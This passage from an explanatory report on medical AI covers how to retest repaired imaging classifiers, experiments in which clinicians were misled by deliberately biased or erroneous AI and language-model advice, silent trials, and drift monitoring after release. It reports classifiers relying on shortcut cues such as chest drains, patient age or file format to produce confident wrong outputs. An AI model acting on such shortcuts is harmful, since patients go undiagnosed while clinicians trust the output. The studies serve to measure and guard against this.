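Using the same cue labels to tune and test a repair can also mislead developers. If an automatic detector misses thin drains, it labels those images "no drain". A classifier that still relies on thin drains will then appear to do well without drains, both in tuning and in the final test. Kina and Petersen run this risk because they used the same detector to sort images at every stage.

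Very small validation groups make tuning unreliable even with correct labels. With two images in a group, a classifier that is right half the time has a one in four chance of getting both right. If developers try 20 equally poor settings, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or more than 99%. Larger groups reduce the problem but do not remove it. For the follicles, Delzer and Bender chose a projection setting that reached 76.6% in the final test, although another would have reached 81.1%.

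### The retest

These studies do not set a pass mark for a repaired medical classifier. Developers should therefore set their own limits before they see the results, with advice from clinicians about which errors matter most. A reasonable retest would require the following:

1. **New test images.** Nobody has used them to choose or tune the repair, and people have checked their cue labels independently.
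2. **Stable results when the cue changes.** Developers compare the original mix of cases with a balanced and a reversed one, as Müller and Berens did. The AUC stays within the agreed margin.
3. **Acceptable errors in every group.** At the clinic's cutoff, sensitivity without the cue and specificity with it both reach their minimum, and no other patient group falls below its own.
4. **Few changed decisions after editing.** Adding or removing the cue changes no more decisions than the agreed limit.
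5. **A new search for cues.** Developers inspect the repaired model again and test it at a hospital that supplied no data for the original training or the repair.

For the third requirement, the lower end of the confidence interval should reach the minimum. Suppose the minimum sensitivity is 0.80 for cases without a drain, and the repaired classifier scores 0.82 on 246 of them. The 95% interval runs from about 0.77 to 0.87, so the classifier does not pass. With the same number of cases, it would need a score of about 0.85.

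Developers should also repeat the repair with different random starting points, because a method that works only occasionally may fail at the next update. But the retest has to cover the exact version they intend to release. If that version fails, they need new test images for the next attempt, because trying further settings on the same images would turn them into tuning data. If the device is already on the market, regulators may also have to approve the change.

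## Whether clinicians catch a shortcut error

Even a repaired classifier will make some errors, and many hospitals rely on clinicians to reject them. This safeguard works only if clinicians can recognise a wrong output. Researchers have tested whether they can by giving them outputs known to be wrong and measuring how their decisions change.

### A model that judged patients by age

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to a real shortcut. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

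The first two cases had no AI output and provided a baseline. The next six came with a model's predictions. Three of these cases used a standard model, and three used models the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to receive the predictions alone.

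Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

When predictions were biased, clinicians who had heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those without, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped only a little or not at all. The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model.

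Most of the loss came from lower specificity, as clinicians accepted diagnoses their patients did not have. The 11.3-point loss was also much larger than the 2.9-point gain from the standard model, so biased predictions like these in about a fifth of cases would cancel out the benefit in the rest (0.2 × 11.3 ≈ 0.8 × 2.9).

The study was an online survey, so participants could not examine the patient again or order another test, as clinicians on a ward can. They were fairly young (median age 34). Radiologists might have understood the heatmaps better.

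### Wrong suggestions and the reader's experience

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contradictory evidence. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

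*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. The table compares the two experiments. Its last two columns cover only scans on which the AI raised a false alarm.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Scans rated unremarkable, AI false alarm |
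|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped readers in both experiments but fully protected them only in the second, where each percentage comes from just 30 readings. The mammography figures overstate the harm to expect in practice. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and Diagnostic Imaging noted that the researchers did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been hard to rate.

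In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial tool. On 14 mammograms where the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they fixated on these images slightly less often with the tool (0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47), but that change seems too small to explain the whole drop.

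This result matters for anyone who treats a classifier and a reader as independent checks. Suppose a classifier misses 100 of 1,000 cancers and readers confirm all the others. If readers catch 71% of the missed cancers, 29 remain undetected, but if the lack of a flag from the classifier lowers that rate to 39%, 61 remain undetected.

False alarms did less damage. On 14 mammograms without cancer that the tool had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers therefore suggested vendors prioritize avoiding missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms. This may be good advice for experienced specialists, but it is riskier for others, since false alarms misled the inexperienced readers of brain scans, and the hospital clinicians in the survey accepted false diagnoses.

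### Wrong advice from language models

Large language models give advice in fluent prose, which might make a mistake either easier to spot or more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

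The physicians with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The difference was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether the form of the advice matters. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with CT or MRI images. One group worked alone, and the others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older multimodal model. The output included GPT-4's mistakes. The last column shows how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's when GPT-4 was wrong. Where there are two figures, the first is for correct explanations and the second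 for incorrect ones.

| Output | Gain in accuracy over working alone | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0%, 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3%, 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues concluded that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct a model's errors. The last column does not support this very well, because radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning agreed with the model's wrong diagnoses about as often as those shown hardly any explanation. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases versus 75%). When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

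Human advice can mislead people too. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label.

### Why shortcut errors are hard to notice

Most of these experiments used errors that the researchers had inserted or selected. A real shortcut error may be harder to catch, partly because the classifier is usually right. The hypothetical classifier described earlier had a sensitivity of 0.95 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.60 for those without. Suppose its specificity is 0.90 and it reads 1,000 X-rays, of which 40 show a collapsed lung with a drain and 10 show one without.

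| | X-rays | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 40 | 2 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 10 | 4 |
| No collapsed lung | 950 | 855 |

Of the 861 X-rays the classifier did not flag, 855 show no collapsed lung. A radiologist who trusted it on all 861 would be right 99.3% of the time and would have good reason to feel confident in it. But four of the six collapsed lungs it missed would be in untreated patients.

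Clinicians may also be unable to see the cue. A radiologist can see a chest drain but not the traces of scanning or compression that a neural network can use to identify the hospital. Even a visible cue may not arouse suspicion, because the radiologist sees only the classifier's output and has no reason to wonder what it would have been without the drain.

Radiologists seldom find out that they were wrong. Taib and colleagues needed pathology results or three years of follow-up to establish which of the tool's outputs were errors. A radiologist who misses a cancer on a mammogram usually goes straight on to the next scan, and another doctor may diagnose the cancer years later.

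An evaluation can also miss a classifier's errors if its labels contain the same errors. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a classifier trained on labels from a public repository. Measured against the repository's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the classifier to 65.3% with it. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then read the same images and considered 23 indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant.

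The students were not clinicians, and the panel members often disagreed before discussing the images. Still, the study illustrates how a clinician who accepts a classifier's error can be scored as correct if the reference label has the same error.

### Trials in which AI helped

Many studies have found that clinicians do better with AI. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. According to the Radiological Society of North America, the radiologists were more accurate overall with a commercial AI tool, and eye-tracking showed that they spent more time looking at areas with real lesions. Their mean sensitivity and specificity did not clearly differ with and without the tool.

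This does not contradict the results of Taib and colleagues, who deliberately included many of the tool's errors and reported results for those cases separately. An overall result combines the cases in which AI helps with those in which it misleads. If the AI is usually right, the average can improve even while readers miss more of the cancers that the AI missed.

Both effects may have occurred in a trial reported in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026). Thirteen family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. Their top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with an AI assistant and 62.3% of those without one. The doctors' first diagnosis matched the assistant's main suggestion in 55.8% of the consultations where that suggestion was wrong.

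However, the assistant also ran in the background when doctors worked without it, and their first diagnosis matched its hidden wrong suggestion in 38.8% of those consultations. Many of the matching errors would therefore have happened anyway. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear from the trial how much the wrong suggestions influenced the doctors.

Clinicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had access to a language model with others who used only conventional resources. The 50 physicians' median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. Encouraging clinicians to distrust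 AI in general could therefore make them reject more correct outputs, so they need some way to tell which outputs to doubt.

Evidence from real care is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment could not be reliably distinguished from those of doctors without one. This suggests the doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale, but the comparison did not test what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

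### Which safeguards have support

An experiment led by Pesapane gives little support to the common proposal that clinicians should record their own reading before they see the AI's output. Yet in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on the AI's answer.

In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms and shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed it in 65 of 180 altered cases (36.1%). When they made their own reading first, they changed it to match the wrong rating in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The margin of error for the difference is about ±10 points, so reading first could still have a moderate benefit. Recording the first reading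 also lets a hospital count how often radiologists change a correct reading to a wrong one after seeing the AI's rating.

Heatmaps halved both rates, to 17.8% and 17.2%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*. This is much more encouraging than the result for biased models. The difference may be because the researchers altered the ratings but apparently not the heatmaps, so a heatmap could contradict the false rating beside it. With a real shortcut, the heatmap and the output come from the same flawed strategy. The radiologists also did the heatmap readings last, so practice may have helped. In another study, cited in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), AI raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

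Some evidence supports showing clinicians how uncertain a model's recommendations are. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

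The trial does not show which of the two cues helped. The other models in the trial could evaluate ChatGPT's recommendation independently, which may not be possible when a classifier relies on a shortcut. A second classifier trained on the same X-rays could rely on the same drains and confirm the error. A shortcut can also make a classifier confident in a wrong answer, so its confidence score may not reveal the error.

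Hiding doubtful outputs has mixed results. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians further cases of respiratory failure. Wrong predictions lowered the accuracy of their treatment decisions from 62% to 50%. Clinicians regained part of that accuracy when they saw, instead of the wrong predictions, a message that the model deferred to them. But they then left significantly more conditions untreated than when they worked without AI, even though they had confirmed that the message did not mean the patient was healthy.

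Hiding wrong predictions would also be harder in a hospital than in the experiment, where the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A hospital would have to identify doubtful predictions without knowing the diagnosis. If the cue was known, it could withhold the affected results, such as the chest-drain classifier's negative results for patients without a drain, but it would need to check that radiologists did not take a missing result as reassurance.

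General training in AI is not enough. Wrong recommendations misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Training on a specific known failure seems more promising. In the earlier experiment with dog-breed classifiers, people tended to reject a flawed classifier only if they knew about the possible cues and also saw scores for how much it relied on them. A similar warning for the chest-drain classifier would state its sensitivity with and without a drain, and that an unflagged X-ray is not reassuring if the patient has no drain. Before relying on such a warning, a hospital should test it with radiologists on cases the classifier has missed.

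## Silent trials and monitoring after release

The tests described so far use existing images, and a hospital's future patients may differ from the patients in those images. In a silent trial, the hospital runs the classifier on live cases but hides the output from everyone making decisions about the patients. A wrong output therefore cannot mislead a clinician, and the clinicians' diagnoses stay independent of the classifier. Both advantages disappear once staff can see the output, so monitoring after release relies on weaker evidence.

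### Running a silent trial

A silent trial has five steps:

1. Before it starts, the team fixes the software version, the cutoff, the number of cases it needs and the results that would end the trial.
2. The hospital connects the classifier to its live images and stores each output where the treating clinicians cannot see it.
3. Reviewers who have not seen the outputs establish the reference diagnosis, for unflagged cases as well as flagged ones.
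4. Analysts compare the errors by site, scanner and patient group, and by whether each suspected cue is present.
5. The team investigates any shortfall. If it changes the classifier as a result, it runs another trial on new patients.

The third step is usually the most expensive. Suppose 200 of 10,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.88 and flags 5% of the other images. It then flags 666 images and misses 24 collapsed lungs among the 9,334 unflagged images. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged images would contain only two or three of the missed cases. Routine radiology reports can serve as a cheaper reference because the radiologists wrote them without seeing the classifier's output. The reports also contain mistakes, some of which later scans can reveal.

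Stopping rules make it harder for a team to explain away a bad result. For the chest-drain classifier, the team might agree to stop if the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity in patients without a drain is below 0.80. If the classifier caught 30 of the first 50 cases in these patients, the interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.74 and the trial would end. Frequent checks raise the chance that a sound classifier fails by bad luck, so the plan should limit the number of checks. The plan should also specify what reviewers do if they find an urgent case that the treating team has missed.

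### A trial that exposed a file format

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a classifier for infants with swollen kidneys. The classifier used ultrasound images to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. The first silent trial ran from August to December 2020 and covered 523 kidney examinations from 150 patients.

| Test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
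|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, model adjusted for age and side | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, images saved as JPEG files | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first trial, the classifier flagged every kidney. The researchers suspected that the patients' age and the side of the affected kidney were causing this, since both differed significantly from the training data. The infants in the trial were 35 weeks old on average, compared with 61 weeks in the training data. But adjusting the model for age and side hardly helped.

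The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs restored most of the lost performance. That recovery is good evidence of the cause, because the researchers changed little else. The case also illustrates why a significant difference between two datasets is not enough to explain a failure.

Kwong and colleagues had used the first trial to repair the model, so they tested it on new patients in a second trial with 711 examinations. They compared results by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal code, and sensitivity was at least 95% in every group that included obstructed kidneys. Some of these groups were tiny. The 100% sensitivity for girls, for example, comes from six examinations. The researchers also wrote that specificity was above 50% in all groups, but their results give 48% for left-sided swelling.

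### Silent trials from 2025 and 2026

Recent trials have found smaller drops. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes one that ran for three months in 2025, in which the system checked 884 clinical notes for side effects of immune treatments. It did worse than on past records, which the researchers attributed to changes in documentation and patient mix. Its severity grades matched human review in 62% of the notes.

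*From prediction to practice* reports a 13-month trial of a model that predicts missed MRI appointments rather than diagnoses. The model's AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 on 5,882 new appointments. Its most predictive feature was a label showing that staff had given no reason for the appointment. About 13–15% of appointments had this label in the 2015–2019 training data, but only 5–6% did later. The label probably reflected how staff filled in the booking form, so a change in office habits could weaken the model without any change in the patients.

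Hospitals also use silent trials to prepare for release. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a project in which a hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) first ran a chest X-ray tool without showing its output to radiologists. The team used the trial results to choose settings and prepare the tool's safety documents.

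In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to February 2026 and found only 18 empirical studies of clinical AI after development. They name four that used silent or staged introduction. They also cite a review of silent trials by Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), which found wide variation in terminology and reporting, and no formal guidance. Because reporting varies, counts of trials that examined subgroups or the causes of failures may miss checks that teams made but did not report. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* sets a minimum for this stage that includes bias checks across patient groups and stress tests on difficult images, such as those with severe metal artefacts.

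A silent trial cannot show how clinicians will respond to the output, and it covers only the patients, scanners and software in use at the time. Its results are still valuable later as a baseline from before the classifier could influence anyone.

### What a hospital can monitor after release

After release, a hospital can track five kinds of information.

| What to track | Delay | Labelling cost | Failures it misses |
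|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as image properties and patients' ages | Days to months, depending on the number of images | None | Errors in patients the classifier has always handled badly |
| Outputs, such as the share of images flagged | Days for large changes, months for small ones | None | Falls in sensitivity for rare conditions, and changes that cancel out |
| Agreement with clinicians | Days or weeks | Low if software can read the reports | Errors that clinicians share or copy |
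| Confirmed outcomes | Days to years | High | Missed cases that nobody ever diagnoses |
| Frequency of known cues | Days or weeks | Moderate, mainly to build and check a cue detector | Cues that nobody has listed |

The chest-drain classifier shows how much the choice matters. In the earlier example, its sensitivity fell from 0.88 to 0.67 when the share of collapsed lungs with a drain dropped from 80% to 20%. Suppose again that 2% of all X-rays show a collapsed lung and that the classifier flags 5% of the others. The share of images it flags would be:

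before: 0.02 × 0.88 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.66%

after: 0.02 × 0.67 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.24%

The classifier now misses almost three times as many collapsed lungs, yet the alert rate has hardly moved, because most alerts were false alarms to begin with. The number of images needed to detect a change of d in a known rate p is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). With p = 0.0666 and d = 0.0042, n is about 28,000. If the hospital had to estimate the old rate from an earlier sample, it would need about 54,000 images from each period.

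The same formula gives much smaller numbers for the drains themselves. The table assumes a department that takes 200 X-rays a day.

| What the hospital counts | Before | After | Images needed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 6.66% | 6.24% | 28,000 | 140 |
| Drains, if only patients with collapsed lungs have them | 1.6% | 0.4% | 860 | 4 |
| Drains, if 5% of other patients have them too | 6.5% | 5.3% | 3,300 | 17 |

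Counting drains reveals the change sooner because the share of images with a drain falls by 1.2 percentage points, while the alert rate falls by only 0.42 points. The alert rate would not change at all if the share of X-rays with a collapsed lung rose from 2% to 2.7% at the same time.

Checking sensitivity directly would require only about 25 collapsed lungs, which would turn up in roughly 1,250 X-rays, but someone would have to find the cases the classifier had missed. Counting drains avoids that work if the hospital has a reliable drain detector. However, the count shows only that the mix of patients has changed, and it is useful only because earlier tests had identified the drain as a cue.

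### Detecting changes in the images

Most methods for monitoring inputs do not depend on a known cue. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tested three such methods in a retrospective simulation with 130,486 retinal images from California. They first trained a classifier for diabetic eye disease. Its sensitivity for disease that needs a referral ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups, although the lowest figure came from a group with only 261 test images. A clinic that mainly serves one of these groups could therefore get very different results from the original validation.

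The most successful method trains a second network to distinguish validation images from new ones. If the network does better than chance on images it was not trained on, the two sets must differ. The method requires no diagnoses. The researchers simulated changes by restricting the new images to a single kind of patient or image. The table shows how often the method detected each change after training on 1,000 images, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

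| New images contain only | 50 test images | 100 test images | 500 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other conditions, such as cataract | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| One ethnic group | 72% | 84% | 93% |
| Images of the lowest acceptable quality | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| Women | 4% | 8% | 4% |

The detection rate for women is no better than the false-alarm rate. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal image, and the method needed 30,000 training images to detect the change 79% of the time. Most real changes are also more gradual than these. Koch and colleagues found that smaller increases in the share of low-quality images, with the other images still included, were harder to detect.

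Koch and colleagues treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, because an alarm does not mean that patients are at greater risk. In patients with other conditions, the classifier's overall accuracy was lower than in the rest, but its sensitivity was higher (0.82 compared with 0.58).

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 reached a three-site hospital system in Ontario. The average AUC of a classifier for 14 findings stayed stable through the first wave. A method that combined image features with the classifier's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19, but with a delay. The stable AUC was not necessarily reassuring, because COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings.

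The method's sensitivity varied in ways the researchers could not explain. With 4,000 images in each set, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18–35, but for patients aged 65 or over the increase had to reach 30%. With 500 images, it did not detect even the largest simulated increase in male patients. Kore and colleagues note that a small hospital might need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

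### Alarms and harm

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested whether alarms indicate worse performance. The researchers altered the internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers only in directions that the final layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same. A monitor of the internal features raised an alarm in all six of these tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

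The researchers then changed the images in 30 ways, for example by blurring or darkening them. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. Some of the changes did little damage, so a higher alarm rate is not necessarily better. The average shift in the predicted probabilities was the best guide to how much less accurate those probabilities became, but the feature monitor was a better guide to the loss of AUC. The best monitor therefore depends on which kind of deterioration matters. Both classifiers had failed the study's minimum standard before the experiment began, so these percentages may not apply to better classifiers.

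*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a case of the same problem at Clalit Health Services in Israel, which uses a model with 48 inputs to choose chronic patients for follow-up by nurses. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in the results of one blood test. Clalit then reran the model with and without a correction. According to the paper, a similar shift in a more important input could have affected the scores, which implies that this shift had little effect.

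A hospital that tests 20 quantities every month, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, should expect about one false alarm a month even if nothing has changed. Control charts, which factories have long used, plot a measurement over time and mark the range of normal variation. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends designing them to limit false alarms while detecting real changes as quickly as possible. Unless the hospital collects more data, reducing false alarms means taking longer to detect real changes.

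### Monitoring studies in hospitals

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated live use of two commercial chest X-ray tools by running them on stored images at two NHS trusts, 898 at one and 564 at the other. They tracked the tools' inputs, outputs and agreement with readers. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the monitoring platform.

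The input monitor flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first trust, and the researchers report that 90% of the flagged images had quality problems, such as poor positioning. The proportion flagged means little, because the researchers had set the threshold to flag roughly the most unusual tenth of images. The output monitor raised an alarm for three findings from one tool and one finding from the other. Some of these alarms may be due to chance, because the researchers did not correct for the number of charts they ran.

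Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the tools' results in ten sessions over three months. Their agreement with the tools stayed level at the first trust. At the second, it rose from about 70% to 83%, according to the fitted trend. This might be automation bias, or the readers might have learned when the tool was right. Without confirmed diagnoses, Luis and colleagues could not tell which. They also lost the input and output data from the second trust, because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days.

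The Mayo Clinic has more experience with live monitoring. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes daily, weekly and yearly checks on 17 algorithms developed there, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of these algorithms outline organs or process images rather than classify them. The weekly checks revealed that two algorithms had stopped running. In one case, someone had changed the name of a type of scan, so the images no longer reached the software. In the other, a change to the hospital's systems had disconnected the algorithm, and the team retired it because another model could do the same job.

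A third algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed on a new type of CT scanner. Staff had reported the failures one by one without seeing a pattern. The yearly review traced them to very large images and thin slices, and the team stopped sending such scans to the algorithm. The failures had slowed specialists down, since they took a median of 44 minutes to prepare a case without the AI's outline and 19 minutes with it.

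In all three cases, the software produced no result, which someone was bound to notice eventually. A shortcut error produces a normal-looking result, so counting runs and crashes would not reveal it. Comparing results with radiologists' reports is more likely to. El Arab and colleagues describe a study by Rohren and colleagues (2025) that made this comparison and linked differences in false alarms to the scanner's manufacturer and to image artefacts.

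Another option is to compare the classifier with other models. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) used a group of models to judge how far to trust a detector of bleeding in the brain, and tested the approach on 2,919 scans. This method can be used on commercial products whose internal workings are secret, but the other models may rely on the same shortcut as the classifier.

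### When use changes the outcome data

Clinicians' responses to a classifier's alerts affect the confirmed outcomes used to check whether it still works, which can make a good model look worse. Suppose that 100 patients would deteriorate without extra care, and that a risk model flags 80 of them along with 120 others. If the extra care prevents deterioration in half of those 80, then 40 flagged patients and 20 unflagged ones will deteriorate. The model's sensitivity will appear to be 67% (40 of 60) instead of 80%, and its positive predictive value will appear to be 20% (40 of 200) instead of 40%.

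Kim and colleagues (2025), whose work El Arab and colleagues review, demonstrated this effect and found that monitoring that accounts for it could avoid harmful retraining. A model retrained on these records could wrongly learn that the flagged patients were never in much danger, as the pneumonia models did for patients with asthma.

The opposite error is more worrying for the chest-drain classifier. If radiologists pay less attention to unflagged X-rays, some collapsed lungs never enter the records. The table is based on the assumption that radiologists find half of the cases the classifier misses.

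| | 80% have drains | 20% have drains |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 176 | 134 |
| Missed by the classifier, found by a radiologist | 12 | 33 |
| Missed by both | 12 | 33 |
| True sensitivity | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity according to the records | 0.94 | 0.80 |

After the change, the recorded sensitivity is 0.80, which might meet the hospital's limit. Less careful checking makes the classifier appear to perform better. If radiologists found only a quarter of the missed cases, the recorded sensitivity would be 0.89, higher than the true sensitivity before the change.

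For the same reason, the results of routine use reflect the combined performance of the classifier and the reader. The protocol for an NHS evaluation, *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, counts a false negative when AI-supported imaging misses a cancer, so it measures how accurate readers are with the tool. That accuracy is probably what matters most to patients, but it cannot show whether the classifier itself is getting worse.

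To check a classifier's accuracy after release, a hospital needs some diagnoses that the classifier has not influenced. It can have radiologists read a random sample of X-rays without seeing the classifier's output, including X-rays it did not flag, and follow up patients who return with the same complaint. Thomas and colleagues (2023), whose study El Arab and colleagues include, combined second readings by senior doctors with a search for repeat visits.

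As in the silent trial, a random sample finds few missed cases, so the hospital should sample more heavily where it expects errors and adjust the totals for the uneven sampling. For the chest-drain classifier, it should sample more of the unflagged patients without a drain. When the cues are unknown, the hospital can use Bissoto and colleagues' method to group new images and have reviewers label only a sample from each group.

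### Who monitors, who pays and when to stop

It makes sense for the manufacturer to run the tests on inputs and outputs, and for the hospital to check errors against diagnoses and report changes in use, because each has information the other lacks. The manufacturer knows the validation data, can compare many hospitals, and in the EU is legally responsible for surveillance after sale. Koch and colleagues add that their methods require technical knowledge of the product, so an outside auditor would find them harder to apply. The hospital knows when it has moved a classifier to another department or bought a new scanner, and it holds the patients' later diagnoses.

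Someone independent of the manufacturer should also see the results, because the manufacturer has a financial interest in continued sales. The monitoring platform in the NHS study is one way to arrange this, but its supplier has a financial interest too.

Practical standards for when to act, how often to review the results and who is accountable remain incomplete. According to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, one review of frameworks for introducing clinical AI found that 84% covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after release.

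There is little evidence on cost either. Luis and colleagues left staffing and costs to future research. Labelling probably accounts for much of the expense. If a radiologist needs two minutes for each X-ray, checking 1,250 of them takes about 42 hours. A hospital could ask for a purchase contract that makes the manufacturer pay for this work, arguing that monitoring is part of the cost of the product. If the hospital has to pay, it should count the expense when deciding whether to buy the classifier. Small hospitals have the most difficulty because they collect cases slowly and have fewer staff to examine them, so they may need to pool their results.

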